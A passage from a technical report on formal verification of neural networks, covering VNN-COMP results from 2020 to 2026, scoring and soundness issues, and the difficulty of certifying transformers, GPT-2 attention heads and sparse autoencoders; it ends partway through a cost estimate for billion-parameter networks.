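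For example, suppose throughput levels off at 4,000 subproblems per second and the first bound is −3.0. After eight levels the worst bound is −2.2, a gain of 0.1 per level, so reaching zero takes about 30 levels and 2.1 billion subproblems. That takes six days on one GPU and about 19 hours on eight. If a better bounding method starts at −1.5, the same gain per level requires only 15 levels, or about 65,000 subproblems. Even if each bound takes ten times as long to compute, one GPU finishes in under three minutes.

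## What the verification competition shows, 2020 to 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has run every year since 2020, and its results are probably the best public record of what verifiers can do within a fixed time. In 2026 the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94%. That share depends on which queries people proposed and how much time they allowed for each, so it does not apply to other networks.

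### Rules

A benchmark is a set of related queries, such as one image classifier with 100 images. Verifier teams, other researchers and companies propose benchmarks. According to VNN-COMP, a proposer supplies the networks, the properties and a way to generate queries from a random seed. The proposer also sets a time limit for each query. The limits for one benchmark can total at most six hours, enough for six queries of an hour each or 100 queries of 3.6 minutes each.

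The teams that enter a verifier then vote on the benchmarks. Since 2024, those with votes from at least half of the teams have gone into the regular track, and those with fewer votes into the extended track.

The organisers run all the tools themselves on rented machines of equal cost, and each team chooses whether its machine has a GPU. The organisers time each tool on trivial networks and adjust its time limits to allow for start-up, which took between 0.9 and 10.9 seconds in 2026.

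A proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong verdict loses 150, and an undecided query earns nothing. If the organisers caught every error, guessing would raise the expected score only when the guess had more than a 15/16 chance (about 94%) of being right. Speed has earned no bonus since 2024, so a proof that takes 99 seconds earns the same score as one that takes two.

The best tool on each benchmark gets a score of 100, the others get a proportional share, and negative totals count as zero. A tool's final score is the sum of its benchmark scores, so small benchmarks count as much as large ones. In 2026, each of the 12 queries about safety certificates for control systems was worth 8.3 points, while each of the 1,080 queries about sentence classifiers was worth less than 0.1.

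### The first seven competitions

The competition adopted common file formats and hardware in 2021 and fully automated evaluation in 2022, so the 2020 results are hard to compare with later results. Twelve teams took part in 2021, eleven in 2022 and seven in 2023, according to the competition reports for those years. The organisers scored 12 benchmarks in 2022 and 10 in 2023. α,β-CROWN has won every competition since 2021.

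The table covers the three years in which the competition had two tracks. The 2024 figures come from *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024).

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools ranked | 8 | 7 | 13 |
| Regular benchmarks | 12 | 16 | 24 |
| Extended benchmarks | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Second place | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | Vibecheck |
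| Top-five tools run without a GPU | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The ranking below first place is unstable. NeuralSAT came eighth in 2024, second in 2025 and fourth in 2026. α,β-CROWN has a long winning streak, but the wider shift towards GPUs is more recent. In 2024, the teams in second to fifth place all chose the machine without a GPU.

The number of benchmarks has grown much faster than the size of the largest network. VGG-16, with 138 million parameters, entered the benchmark set in 2022 and was still the largest network in 2026.

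### The 2026 results

The table shows how many regular-track queries three tools solved in 2026. SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal baseline, and Vibecheck is the runner-up.

| Benchmark | Queries | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 823 |
| CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet | 400 | 337 | 336 | 68 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 111 | 0 |
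| nn4sys (computer systems) | 194 | 194 | 184 | 26 |
| CORA (three kinds of training) | 180 | 152 | 152 | 147 |
| Malware classifiers | 150 | 150 | 148 | 149 |
| ReluSplitter | 120 | 120 | 120 | 52 |
| Challenging certified training | 60 | 38 | 33 | 11 |
| Fifteen others | 989 | 970 | 944 | 275 |
| Total | 3,373 | 3,164 | 3,108 | 1,551 |

SafeNLP makes up almost a third of the queries, and its networks have a single hidden layer of 128 neurons and about 4,000 parameters. Without it, α,β-CROWN's share falls from 94% to 91% and SuperSimple's from 46% to 32%.

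α,β-CROWN failed on 209 queries, and 190 of them come from five sets of image classifiers: CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, the vision transformers, CORA and the certified-training networks. Several of these networks are far smaller than VGG-16. The two vision transformers have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 queries open.

A solved query can be a proof or a counterexample, and some benchmarks test almost nothing but the search for counterexamples. On the traffic-sign networks, for example, α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of the 45 queries, and no tool proved any.

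The extended track is even more lopsided. α,β-CROWN received credit for all 245 queries, but 154 of its answers were counterexamples. On three of the six benchmarks, every solved query was false, including all six solved queries on a Collins Aerospace network with 1.2 million input values. The Collins result is good evidence that attacks work at this input size, but it doesn't show whether proofs do.

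### What a minimal baseline can solve

SuperSimple runs a gradient-based attack first, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if all three fail. It never splits a query. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, wrote it to find out how much a non-expert could verify with simple methods, and ran it on the machine without a GPU.

Its 1,551 solved queries consist of 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, which is 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN found but only 27% as many proofs. On SafeNLP, it found all 662 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN did, but only 161 of the 418 proofs.

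The other 1,438 proofs are a rough measure of what tighter bounds and splitting add, but part of the difference probably arose because SuperSimple failed to run on three benchmarks. It proved nothing and found no counterexamples on them, while most tools solved nearly everything.

The baseline also helps identify benchmarks that no longer separate good verifiers from simple ones. It solved 149 of the 150 malware queries, and α,β-CROWN solved all 150. On the CORA benchmark, it solved 147 queries and the best tools solved 152, a difference of only five. Neither α,β-CROWN nor Vibecheck solved the remaining 28 within the limit of about 30 seconds.

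### A runner-up written with an AI coding tool

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. According to Ladner and colleagues, the program combines known techniques, including zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and optimised slopes, with a GPU branch-and-bound solver that Wehbe and Bak think may be new.

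Vibecheck solved 98% as many regular-track queries as α,β-CROWN, which a large team has developed over several years. Vibecheck received no penalties for wrong verdicts, while α,β-CROWN received one. Wehbe and Bak also entered an older verifier, nnenum, which solved 1,378 queries and came eleventh.

This result is striking for software development but less informative about how verification scales. Vibecheck solved nearly the same number of queries as α,β-CROWN on the hard image classifiers, with 158 against 160 on CIFAR-100 and 178 against 177 on TinyImageNet. Because the two programs have different code, their similar results suggest that the shared methods, rather than the quality of the programming, limit performance. The programs are not fully independent, though, since the developers and the coding model could draw on a decade of published papers and code.

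An AI tool that makes verifiers quicker to write could still help indirectly by letting researchers try more bounding and splitting methods, but the 2026 results can't show whether it will.

### Why the yearly scores do not form a growth curve

The winner's share of solved queries is hard to compare across years, mainly because the set of queries changes. In 2026 the teams voted seven benchmarks from the previous year's extended track into the regular one, including the vision transformers and VGG-16. α,β-CROWN solved 85% of the queries on those seven, 63% on the new benchmark of certified-training networks, and 97% on the sixteen benchmarks that were already in the regular track. Its total of 94% therefore depends partly on which benchmarks the teams voted in.

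Proposers also select queries by difficulty. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the α,β-CROWN team removed every image that plain CROWN could verify. For the vision transformers, it also removed images that a strong attack could get misclassified. A power-grid benchmark's designers chose perturbations and thresholds for which a simple attack found no counterexample.

This filtering can make a verifier look much worse than it would on ordinary images. On CIFAR-100 in 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 127 (76%) of the 167 queries that it did not refute. In the earlier measurements on the same two networks, attacks failed on about 40% of test images, and CROWN alone proved about 30% of test images. If α,β-CROWN proves 76% of the remaining 10%, it proves an estimated 94%, roughly, of all the images on which attacks failed.

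Kaulen drew the 60 queries in the certified-training benchmark from the 60,000 mentioned earlier, based on α,β-CROWN's running times. For each of the six networks, Kaulen chose two queries that had taken under 10 seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100 seconds, three that had taken 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that had timed out. The timeout rate on the 60 queries mostly reflects these proportions.

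The time limit for each query depends on the benchmark's total time budget as well as on the problem. With a six-hour budget, a proposer with 200 queries can allow at most 108 seconds for each, and one with 60 can allow 360. Adding queries therefore lowers the limit and can turn slow proofs into timeouts. The budget is not always six hours, since the 2026 limits add up to 15 hours for one benchmark and 11.5 for another.

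Finally, the teams tune their tools. They fix their settings before the organisers publish the final queries, but they already know the networks and the kind of property. NNV's developers choose a different approach for each benchmark, and the α,β-CROWN team publishes a separate competition version and advises people not to use it for other purposes. NeuralSAT's developers, however, say they do no tuning. A user with a new network should probably expect somewhat worse results than those in the competition.

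Many of the people involved also have more than one role. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose 7 of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026, and several organisers develop tools that compete. This is hard to avoid in such a small field, and the vote gives every team a say. But a proposer naturally chooses problems that its own tool can at least load.

The 2025 and 2026 competition reports both suggest adding scored benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

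### The same benchmarks a year apart

Comparing individual benchmarks avoids some of these problems. Thirteen regular benchmarks each had the same number of queries in 2025 and 2026, for a total of 2,417 per year. α,β-CROWN solved 2,318 of them (95.9%) in 2025 and 2,347 (97.1%) in 2026. It solved 31 more queries on CIFAR-100, one fewer on each of two other benchmarks, and the same number on the remaining ten. On most of those ten, including ACAS Xu, it had already solved every query in 2025.

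The table follows three of these benchmarks. The 2025 figures are from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

| Benchmark | Queries | α,β-CROWN, 2025 → 2026 | NeuralSAT, 2025 → 2026 | PyRAT, 2025 → 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 129 → 160 | 112 → 137 | 86 → 119 |
| nn4sys | 194 | 194 → 194 | 120 → 121 | 40 → 163 |
| CORA | 180 | 153 → 152 | 152 → 151 | 148 → 150 |

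On CIFAR-100, all three tools gained between 25 and 33 queries. Both years used the same two kinds of network and a limit of 100 seconds, but the second year used a new random draw of images. An easier draw would produce gains for all three tools, as it may have done for the MNIST networks in 2021 and 2022.

NeuralSAT offers a partial check, because its entry lists the same code version and type of machine in both years. If the listing is correct, its 25 extra queries can't come from better code. But such listings are not always reliable. CORA's entries for 2024 and 2025 give the same version number but link to different repositories.

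PyRAT's improvement on nn4sys is more convincing. It solved four times as many queries as before, while NeuralSAT gained only one and nnenum solved 22 in both years, so the benchmark doesn't seem to have become easier. PyRAT's team had moved from the machine without a GPU to one with an A10G GPU, so the gain combines new hardware with a year of development. The machines cost the same to rent, so the gain is still progress for a user with a fixed budget.

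On the CORA benchmark, the number of queries each of the three tools solved changed by at most two, and about 30 queries remained unsolved.

A two-year comparison like this can show when a tool has caught up with the leaders. It is a poor way to measure how quickly verifiers are progressing to larger networks, because the networks in these benchmarks stayed about the same size.

### Checking the parameter counts

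People are likely to quote the overview of network sizes in the 2026 report, but some of its entries appear to be wrong. It lists Yolo, the object-detection benchmark, as having 22,000 to 37 million parameters and 1 to 308 inputs, almost the same as its entry for nn4sys. But Yolo has only one network, which takes 3 × 52 × 52 images, or 8,112 inputs.

The CIFAR-100 entry is also doubtful. It lists 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, but the benchmark's designers describe the larger network as almost identical to a standard ResNet-18, which has about 11 million. For TinyImageNet, the overview lists 9,408 inputs, which matches 56 × 56-pixel images, but the description gives 64 × 64. The overview also places several benchmarks in the extended track, but the results list them under the regular track.

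The other parameter counts in the overview agree with the layer sizes. A SafeNLP network with 30 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and two outputs has 4,226 parameters, and the overview lists 4,000. A network with seven layers of 250 neurons has 575,260 parameters on MNIST and 1,147,260 on CIFAR-10, which also match the overview.

Even a correct parameter count can mislead about a network's complexity. The largest two-level lattice networks have 67 million parameters, about half as many as VGG-16. That number is very close to 8,192², so it probably comes from one large, mostly zero matrix in the rearranged version that general verifiers use. The function the network computes has only 64 linear pieces with two inputs, so it can be described by 192 coefficients and the lists of which pieces belong together.

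Anyone who wants to plot difficulty against size should therefore count the non-zero weights in the published network files instead of copying the overview.

### Wrong verdicts

Every recent competition has produced some wrong answers. In 2026 the organisers counted 1,135 in the regular track, including missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955. Its developer traced its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out. NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong answers, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. The other five tools gave none.

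Penalties for wrong answers moved NeuralSAT from third place to fourth. On SafeNLP, its 963 correct answers earned 9,630 points, but its 86 errors lost 12,900, so its total was −3,270 and its score was zero. Eight errors on another benchmark also reduced its score there to zero. Without these penalties, its correct answers on the two benchmarks would have added about 140 points to its overall score.

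A wrong proof is harder to catch than a wrong counterexample. The organisers can run the network on a claimed counterexample, but they usually have no independent way to check a proof. A wrong proof therefore earns 10 points unless another tool finds a valid counterexample to the same query, in which case the organisers penalise it.

The vision transformer results show the weakness of this rule. In 2026 ACT claimed proofs for all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and no other tool proved more than 111. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but its result deserves suspicion because ACT solved only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 queries and gave wrong answers on two other benchmarks. The designers of the vision transformer benchmark had also removed the images with easily found counterexamples, so a faulty proof was unlikely to be exposed. They warn that this version may not reveal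 unsound verifiers.

An earlier case involved the same networks. In 2024, the α,β-CROWN team discovered that the competition version of Marabou, which finished third that year, could report vision-transformer properties as proved where counterexamples were expected. Brix and colleagues trace the problem to the commercial solver that Marabou called, which could wrongly report that no counterexample existed.

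Two benchmarks test for such errors directly. One encodes logic formulas with known answers as ReLU networks. The other, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its designers hid from standard attacks. In 2026, α,β-CROWN's only wrong verdict and NeuralSAT's other eight wrong verdicts were all on SoundnessBench.

### Numerical tolerance before 2026

Some disagreements come from rounding rather than faulty logic. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, computing 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right gives 0, because 100,000,001 is rounded to 100,000,000. Subtracting first gives 1. Processors and GPUs can add the same numbers in different orders, so one network can produce slightly different outputs on two machines. A counterexample that barely violates the property on one machine may satisfy it on the other.

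Earlier competitions allowed small constraint violations to account for such differences. But this tolerance can make a true property false, so a proof and a counterexample for the same query can both count as correct.

In 2025 the organisers published two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ on the violation. The choice greatly affected tools that gave unreliable proofs. SobolBox estimates a network's output range by sampling and optimisation, and reports a proof if the estimated range excludes a violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as unsound. On SafeNLP it reported 795 proofs, but α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples to 647 of the 1,080 queries, so at most 433 of those proofs could be correct. The check with no tolerance penalised only 21 of its answers there, and SobolBox scored 64 out of 100. With the tolerance, the number of its verdicts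 counted as wrong across all benchmarks rose from 55 to 437.

A similar conflict occurred on CIFAR-100. NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 queries and α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 queries received both verdicts. Both tools still received full credit in the strict results, but with the tolerance, the organisers counted 19 of NNV's proofs as wrong. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors. In 2026, NNV reported 93 proofs on this benchmark and received no penalties.

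### The 2026 rule

For 2026 the organisers set separate rules for a counterexample's input and output. The input must now lie inside the allowed set, with no tolerance. The organisers then run the network on that input, using a fixed software version on a CPU. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and can overturn another tool's proof. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but its counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof.

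In the hand-worked network, for example, the smallest margin at ε = 1.49999 is 3 − 2 × 1.49999 = 0.00002, so the property is true. A tool that submits the corner (2.49999, 2.49999) as a counterexample is wrong by only 0.00002 and would get 10 points, the same as a tool that proves the property.

This seems to have happened at least once in 2026. On a benchmark of 50 queries about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, the competition must have given credit for both answers on at least one query.

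The rule is a reasonable compromise for a contest, because it doesn't penalise tools for rounding differences they can't control, but it is too lenient for a safety case. A user should check any counterexample by running the network on the hardware that will be used in practice. If a proof's margin is close to the size of the rounding error, the user should treat the result as undecided unless the verifier accounts for rounding. In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check, which would expose a wrong proof even when no other tool finds a counterexample.

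## Transformers and language models

Two of the hardest networks in the 2026 competition were vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Language models use the same architecture but are far larger. GPT-2 small, an early example, has 124 million parameters.

A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as pieces of text or patches of an image, and turns each token into a vector called an embedding. A stack of blocks then updates these vectors. In each block, an attention layer moves information between tokens, and a small feedforward network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Both add their results to the token's running vector, called the residual stream.

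For each token i, attention computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, all linear functions of the vector that enters the layer. It then computes

aᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, sᵢⱼ = exp(aᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(aᵢₗ), oᵢ = Σⱼ sᵢⱼvⱼ,

where d is the length of a query. The score aᵢⱼ measures how well token j matches token i's query. The softmax function turns the scores into weights sᵢⱼ that sum to 1, and the output oᵢ is a weighted average of the values. A layer contains several such calculations, called heads.

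### Bounding a product

A ReLU network multiplies only by fixed weights, whereas an attention head multiplies queries by keys and then attention weights by values, all of which vary over the input set.

Suppose x and y each range over [−r, r]. At the centre, the tightest linear bounds on xy lie r² above and r² below the true product, so the gap between them is 2r². For a ReLU with the same input range, the gap at the kink is r/2.

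| r | ReLU gap | Product gap | ReLU gap after one split | Product gap after one split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 200 | 0 | 100 |

The product has a smaller gap than the ReLU when r is below 0.25 and a larger gap when r is above it. Beyond that point the difference grows quickly, because doubling r doubles the ReLU's gap but quadruples the product's. Ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so products loosen the bounds most in deep networks.

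Products also lack two properties that keep ReLU searches manageable. First, a ReLU becomes stable once its input range lies on one side of zero, but a product's gap stays at 2r² wherever the ranges of its factors are centred. Second, one split makes a ReLU exact, but halving the range of one factor only halves the product's gap. No finite number of splits removes that gap, so products have no equivalent of the 2ᵏ limit on leaves for k unstable neurons.

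Queries and keys often depend on the same inputs, which makes the bounds from simple methods even looser. If q = 3 + t and k = 3 − t, with t between −1 and 1, the product is 9 − t² and lies between 8 and 9. Interval arithmetic gives 4 to 16, and the tightest linear bounds give 8 to 10.

### Softmax and normalisation

Errors in the scores then pass through the exponentials in softmax. If two tokens have scores that can each vary by up to 0.5 in either direction from the same value, each weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. If the scores can vary by up to 2, each weight lies between 0.02 and 0.98, which is barely narrower than the range of 0 to 1 that holds for any softmax weight.

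Separate bounds on the attention weights also ignore that the weights sum to 1. Suppose s₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, s₂ between 0.2 and 0.5, and s₃ between 0.1 and 0.3. These ranges allow s₁ = s₂ = 0.5, so they don't guarantee that the first token always receives the most attention. But s₁ + s₃ is at least 0.6, so s₂ can be at most 0.4, and the first token's weight is always the largest by at least 0.1. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) build this constraint into their verifier in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* and solve the resulting problem with a simple greedy procedure.

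Most language models also normalise each token's vector, typically by subtracting the mean of its coordinates and dividing by their standard deviation. The standard deviation also varies with the input. If it and a centred coordinate both lie between 0.5 and 1.5, interval arithmetic gives a range of 0.33 to 3 for their quotient. Normalisation stops ranges from growing indefinitely, because no coordinate of a normalised vector with n coordinates can exceed √(n − 1) in size. This limit is 27.7 for GPT-2 small, where n is 768, but a typical coordinate is around 1, so a bound near the limit is almost useless.

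### Every token adds work

If every token may vary, the effective input dimension is the number of tokens times the embedding length. Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on inputs with 6,144 varying coordinates, which correspond to only eight tokens.

The number of products of two varying quantities grows faster still. Each GPT-2 token attends to itself and all earlier tokens, and each such pair requires 768 multiplications for the scores and 768 for the outputs. Eight tokens therefore require about 55,000 of these products per layer, compared with about 25,000 activations in the MLP. With 1,000 tokens, the layer has 769 million products and 3 million activations.

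### From words to embeddings

Verifiers work on continuous input sets, but text changes in whole words. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the usual way to build a continuous set from text. At each position, the verifier takes the convex hull (the smallest convex region containing a set of points) of the embeddings of the original word and its synonyms. Each position can vary independently within its region. For a ten-word sentence with five choices per word, ten regions therefore cover almost 10 million possible sentences.

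Many verifiers then enlarge each region to a box. If three synonyms had the two-dimensional embeddings (1, 0), (1.2, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.6), the box would run from 0.8 to 1.2 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 0.6 in the second. A proof for this box covers all three words. But the box also contains points that aren't the embedding of any word, such as (0.8, 0), so a counterexample may not correspond to any sentence.

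The competition's sentence classifiers are small networks that take vectors as input and contain no transformer. Ladner and colleagues explain that the benchmark's designers rewrote each sentence in several ways, including with another language model, and used Sentence-BERT to turn each version into a vector. The input set is the smallest box containing those vectors. The proof covers the classifier but not Sentence-BERT, and the vector for a new paraphrase can fall outside the box.

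Much of the research instead uses an ε-box around the original embeddings. Zhang, Huang and colleagues found that a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so a proof at that radius does not cover replacing even one word.

They also tested real paraphrases on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using sets up to 3,500 times as wide as the ε-box. For each of three groups of five paraphrases, they checked whether the most-attended token in the first layer always stayed the same. They proved this for 43% to 57% of queries in one head and 0% to 57% in the other.

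### Proofs about whole transformers

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi et al., 2020) and *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert et al., 2021) are two early papers on certifying transformers. Both replace the query–key product with linear bounds, which lose some of the dependence between queries and keys.

Verifying transformers remains hard, as the small size of the competition's vision transformers shows. One has two layers and divides each CIFAR-10 image into four patches, while the other has three layers and uses 16 patches. Both have three attention heads per layer. Ladner and colleagues note that the designers deliberately made the models shallow and narrow. The designers also replaced the usual normalisation with batch normalisation, which is linear after training because its constants are then fixed.

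α,β-CROWN proved 61.5% of the 200 queries in 2026, after the filtering described earlier had removed the easy images. Each query had a perturbation radius of 1/255 and a limit of 100 seconds. The networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, so small size has a clear price in accuracy.

In 2023, only two of seven tools, α,β-CROWN and Marabou, attempted these networks, according to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023). The report warned that Marabou's competition version was unsound on this benchmark, so the tool's early results there are poor evidence of progress.

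Zhang, Huang and colleagues report results for much larger models, at a radius of 0.002. On BERT-tiny, they certified that the sentiment label stays the same for 95% of the sentences they tested, in 0.7 seconds each. On GPT-2 small, they certified for 45 of 50 inputs that the predicted next token stays ahead of the others among the 20 most likely, in about 18 seconds each. When they compared it with the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, they could certify only 20 of the 50.

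These end-to-end results are not strict proofs, because they rely on an estimated error bound. The method replaces the earlier layers with a linear approximation and adds an allowance for the error. Zhang, Huang and colleagues derive a guaranteed bound on that error, but for these results they estimated it by sampling and multiplied the estimate by 1.5 for BERT-tiny and 2 for GPT-2. On a small four-layer transformer, the guaranteed bound was at least 75 times the sampled estimate, so using it there would make the allowance much larger.

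They call the results sound and report that attacks found no counterexample to any certified result in 450 tests. This is encouraging, but attacks can miss counterexamples for the same reason that sampling can underestimate an error.

Ladner and colleagues also list *ZonoGPT*, a September 2026 preprint by Duong, Le and Nguyen of the NeuralSAT team, which aims to verify large GPT models with zonotope-style methods. Before using it as evidence about scale, readers would need to check the perturbation radius, how many tokens vary, and whether the sets are propagated without a break from the embeddings to the output.

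### Attention inside GPT-2

More of the work on GPT-2 concerns single layers. Zhang, Huang and colleagues asked whether an attention head keeps giving its largest weight to the same token when all the embeddings vary within an ε-box. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the verifier only has to compare them.

Their sets are polynomial zonotopes, which extend ordinary zonotopes by allowing products of error terms. In the earlier example, where q = 3 + t and k = 3 − t, the verifier stores the product as 9 − t² and gets the exact range of 8 to 9. But multiplying two expressions with h terms each gives h² terms, and the next layer multiplies them again. Carrying these sets through GPT-2 layer by layer certified no queries in the second layer, so the method uses a linear approximation for the layers before the one it is checking.

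The table shows the share of queries certified. The attack column shows the share for which an attack found no change, which is an upper limit on the share any method could certify.

| Model and layer | ε | Survived attack | Polynomial zonotopes | Intervals | CROWN | Time per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first | 0.001 | 72.7% | 70.2% | 52.3% | 43.5% | 5 s |
| GPT-2 small, second | 0.001 | 78.1% | 47.9% | 26.9% | 0.2% | 22 s |
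| GPT-2 medium, second | 0.0005 | 90.9% | 41.1% | 10.7% | 0.8% | 2,700 s |

In the first layer, the new method certified nearly everything that survived the attack, and those results do not depend on the sampled error estimate. In the second layer, the share it certified was 30 points below the share that survived. Zhang, Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the linear approximation, which keeps only 128 of the 6,144 input directions separate and combines the rest.

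CROWN almost completely fails in the second layer because its linear bounds on softmax become extremely loose when it propagates them backwards. Interval bounds do better there, although CROWN is usually tighter on ReLU networks.

The last two rows are a rare measurement of how verification time changes with model size. GPT-2 medium has about three times as many parameters as GPT-2 small and its vectors are a third longer, but each sample took about 120 times as long to verify, at half the perturbation radius. Two models aren't enough to establish a growth rate, but verification time increased far more than the parameter count did.

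The radius matters just as much. Earlier researchers identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer that attend to repeated names. On 60 prompts with a repeated name, the method certified one of these heads on every prompt at ε = 0.0005, on 95% at 0.001 and on none at 0.002. It certified the other head on only 1.7% of prompts at the smallest radius.

### Readable stand-ins for parts of a model

Other work verifies parts of larger language models without verifying attention. To understand a model, researchers often train a second network to imitate part of it in a more readable form. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs the residual stream through a very wide hidden layer in which only a few neurons, called features, are active at once. A transcoder uses the same kind of layer to predict an MLP's output from its input. Researchers then label the features and use the active ones to interpret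 the model.

This works only if the stand-in stays close to the original. Ladner and Althoff measured how far the two can differ over a box of inputs. For each sentence and layer, they searched for the smallest bound δ that the verifier CORA could prove on the difference in every output coordinate. They used an attack to find a lower bound on the true maximum difference. The median search took 1.4 minutes on a laptop with a 16 GB GPU.

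The stand-ins are large but shallow. The SAE for Llama 3.2 1B has 131,072 features and about 537 million weights, almost four times as many as VGG-16. A direct zonotope calculation would store an error coefficient for every pair of features, which would take about 69 GB in 32-bit precision. Because the SAE has only one nonlinear layer, the verifier can instead compute that layer's linear approximation first, then multiply it with the matrices on either side to get a single small matrix. For this SAE, that reduces both time and memory by a factor of 64.

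| Model | Parameters | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | verified bounds | verified bounds |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.0 billion | verified bounds | attacks only |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.2 billion | verified bounds | attacks only |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 1.8 billion | verified bounds | not tested |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6 billion | verified bounds | attacks only |

The parameter counts are for the language models, not the networks inside the queries. An SAE query contains neither attention nor an MLP, since the autoencoder only has to reproduce its own input. A transcoder query includes the MLP, which in the Gemma and Llama models multiplies two varying quantities and would reintroduce the difficulty with products.

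The bounds show substantial differences in every layer. In an early layer of GPT-2, the verified δ for the SAE was below 1, about as large as the changes that adversarial inputs cause in the residual stream. The bounds were larger in later layers in all five models. Looseness in the verifier can't fully explain this, because the attacks on GPT-2 also found larger differences in later layers.

The bounds also grow steeply with the radius. These are median values of δ for GPT-2's SAE at layer 6, before and after retraining with CORA's set-based method:

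| ε | Original SAE | Retrained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

The last row is approximate because the search changed δ in large steps and counted any call that ran past 10 seconds as a failure. Retraining made the bound worse at the smallest radius and better at the others. On boxes built from real paraphrases, retraining lowered the bound by about 90%. On average, 8,433 of the original SAE's 24,576 features could become active somewhere in each of these boxes, although only 74 were active on the original sentence.

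Llama's SAE keeps only its 32 strongest features, so whether it keeps a given feature depends on how strong the others are. The next table shows the first-layer results for three kinds of paraphrase.

| Change to the sentence | Features that may or may not be kept | Median difference found by attack | Median verified δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One synonym | 5,336 | 0.055 | 0.225 |
| Synonyms for all earlier content words | 100,559 | 0.097 | 0.727 |
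| Full rephrasing | 131,037 | 0.187 | 1.935 |

With a full rephrasing, the verifier could determine the status of only 35 of the 131,072 features. The verified bound was finite but ten times the difference the attack found.

A small δ does not mean the interpretation is stable. Even after retraining, only two or three of the 20 strongest features in GPT-2's SAE provably stayed among the top 20 in Ladner and Althoff's experiments. The language model itself may be partly responsible, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its predicted next token in 21% of cases.

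### From single layers to the full model

The SAE and transcoder bounds also depend on how the boxes were built. Ladner and Althoff ran a set of paraphrases through the model, recorded the vector of one chosen word at each layer, and took the smallest box containing the recorded values. A paraphrase they did not run could produce a vector outside that box, where the proof would not apply. To rule this out, a verifier would have to carry the original input set through every earlier layer. They write that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model", and that sets carried through attention and MLPs often become too wide to be useful.

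One proposal is to check one block at a time, using assume-guarantee reasoning. If the verified output set of each block fits inside the box assumed for the next block's inputs, the separate proofs combine into a proof for the whole model. This condition is not yet met. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the assumed box is about five times too small.

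## Estimating the cost at billions of parameters

Nobody seems to have published a verification time for a deep network with billions of parameters, so any figure has to be an estimate. The example here is a hypothetical ReLU network with 100 weight matrices of size 10,000 × 10,000, giving 10 billion parameters and about a million neurons. The first steps of the estimate are mostly arithmetic, but the later ones depend on quantities that nobody has measured at this size.

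### The query

An estimate starts with the property and the input set, because they can change the computation required by a factor of a million for the same network. Suppose the input is one vector of 10,000 coordinates, each of which can move by ε, and the property is that one output stays above one other specified output. Then there is only one margin to bound, and the last backward pass carries one row of coefficients. If the output has to stay above all 9,999 others, that pass carries 9,999 rows.

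### One bounding pass

By the CROWN formula, bounding every neuron takes n³L(L − 1)/2 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁵ multiplications per bound direction, or about 10¹⁶ operations including additions. The formula matched measured times to within a factor of two, but only on networks of up to six layers and width 2,048.

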